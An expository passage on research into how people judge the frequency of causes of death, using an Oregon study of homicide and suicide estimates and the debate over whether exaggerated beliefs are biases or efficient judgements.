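Everyone in the dispute agrees that an Oregon student who said homicide was more common than suicide was wrong according to official records. Her judgements may still have been consistent with one another, as the students' judgements were on average. Whether she used her knowledge well depends on how people she knew had died. If she had known two people who died by suicide and nobody who died by homicide, she had better evidence than the newspaper and ignored it. If she had known nobody who died either way, she may have done as well as she could. The Oregon researchers could not distinguish these cases because they asked some students about their acquaintances and others about the causes of death.

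What she recalled, whether she discounted the news, and whether extreme deaths come to mind more readily than their frequency warrants are questions of fact. Another is how typical the suicide and homicide pair is of the comparisons people make in ordinary life. The two sides of the 1996 exchange often treated this last question as a matter of principle, but a researcher could answer much of it by recording which risks people compare over a few months and then testing them on those comparisons.

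Whether an exaggerated belief counts as an error depends on what the judgement is for, and facts cannot settle that. If an exaggerated fear of house fires leads a man to buy a smoke alarm, Lieder and colleagues can call his belief efficient and Kahneman and Tversky can call it a bias without disagreeing about anything he thought or did. The difference matters more when other people depend on the belief. A health official dividing a budget between preventing suicide and preventing homicide needs an accurate estimate of how many people each one kills, and an efficient exaggeration would lead her to spend the money in the wrong place.
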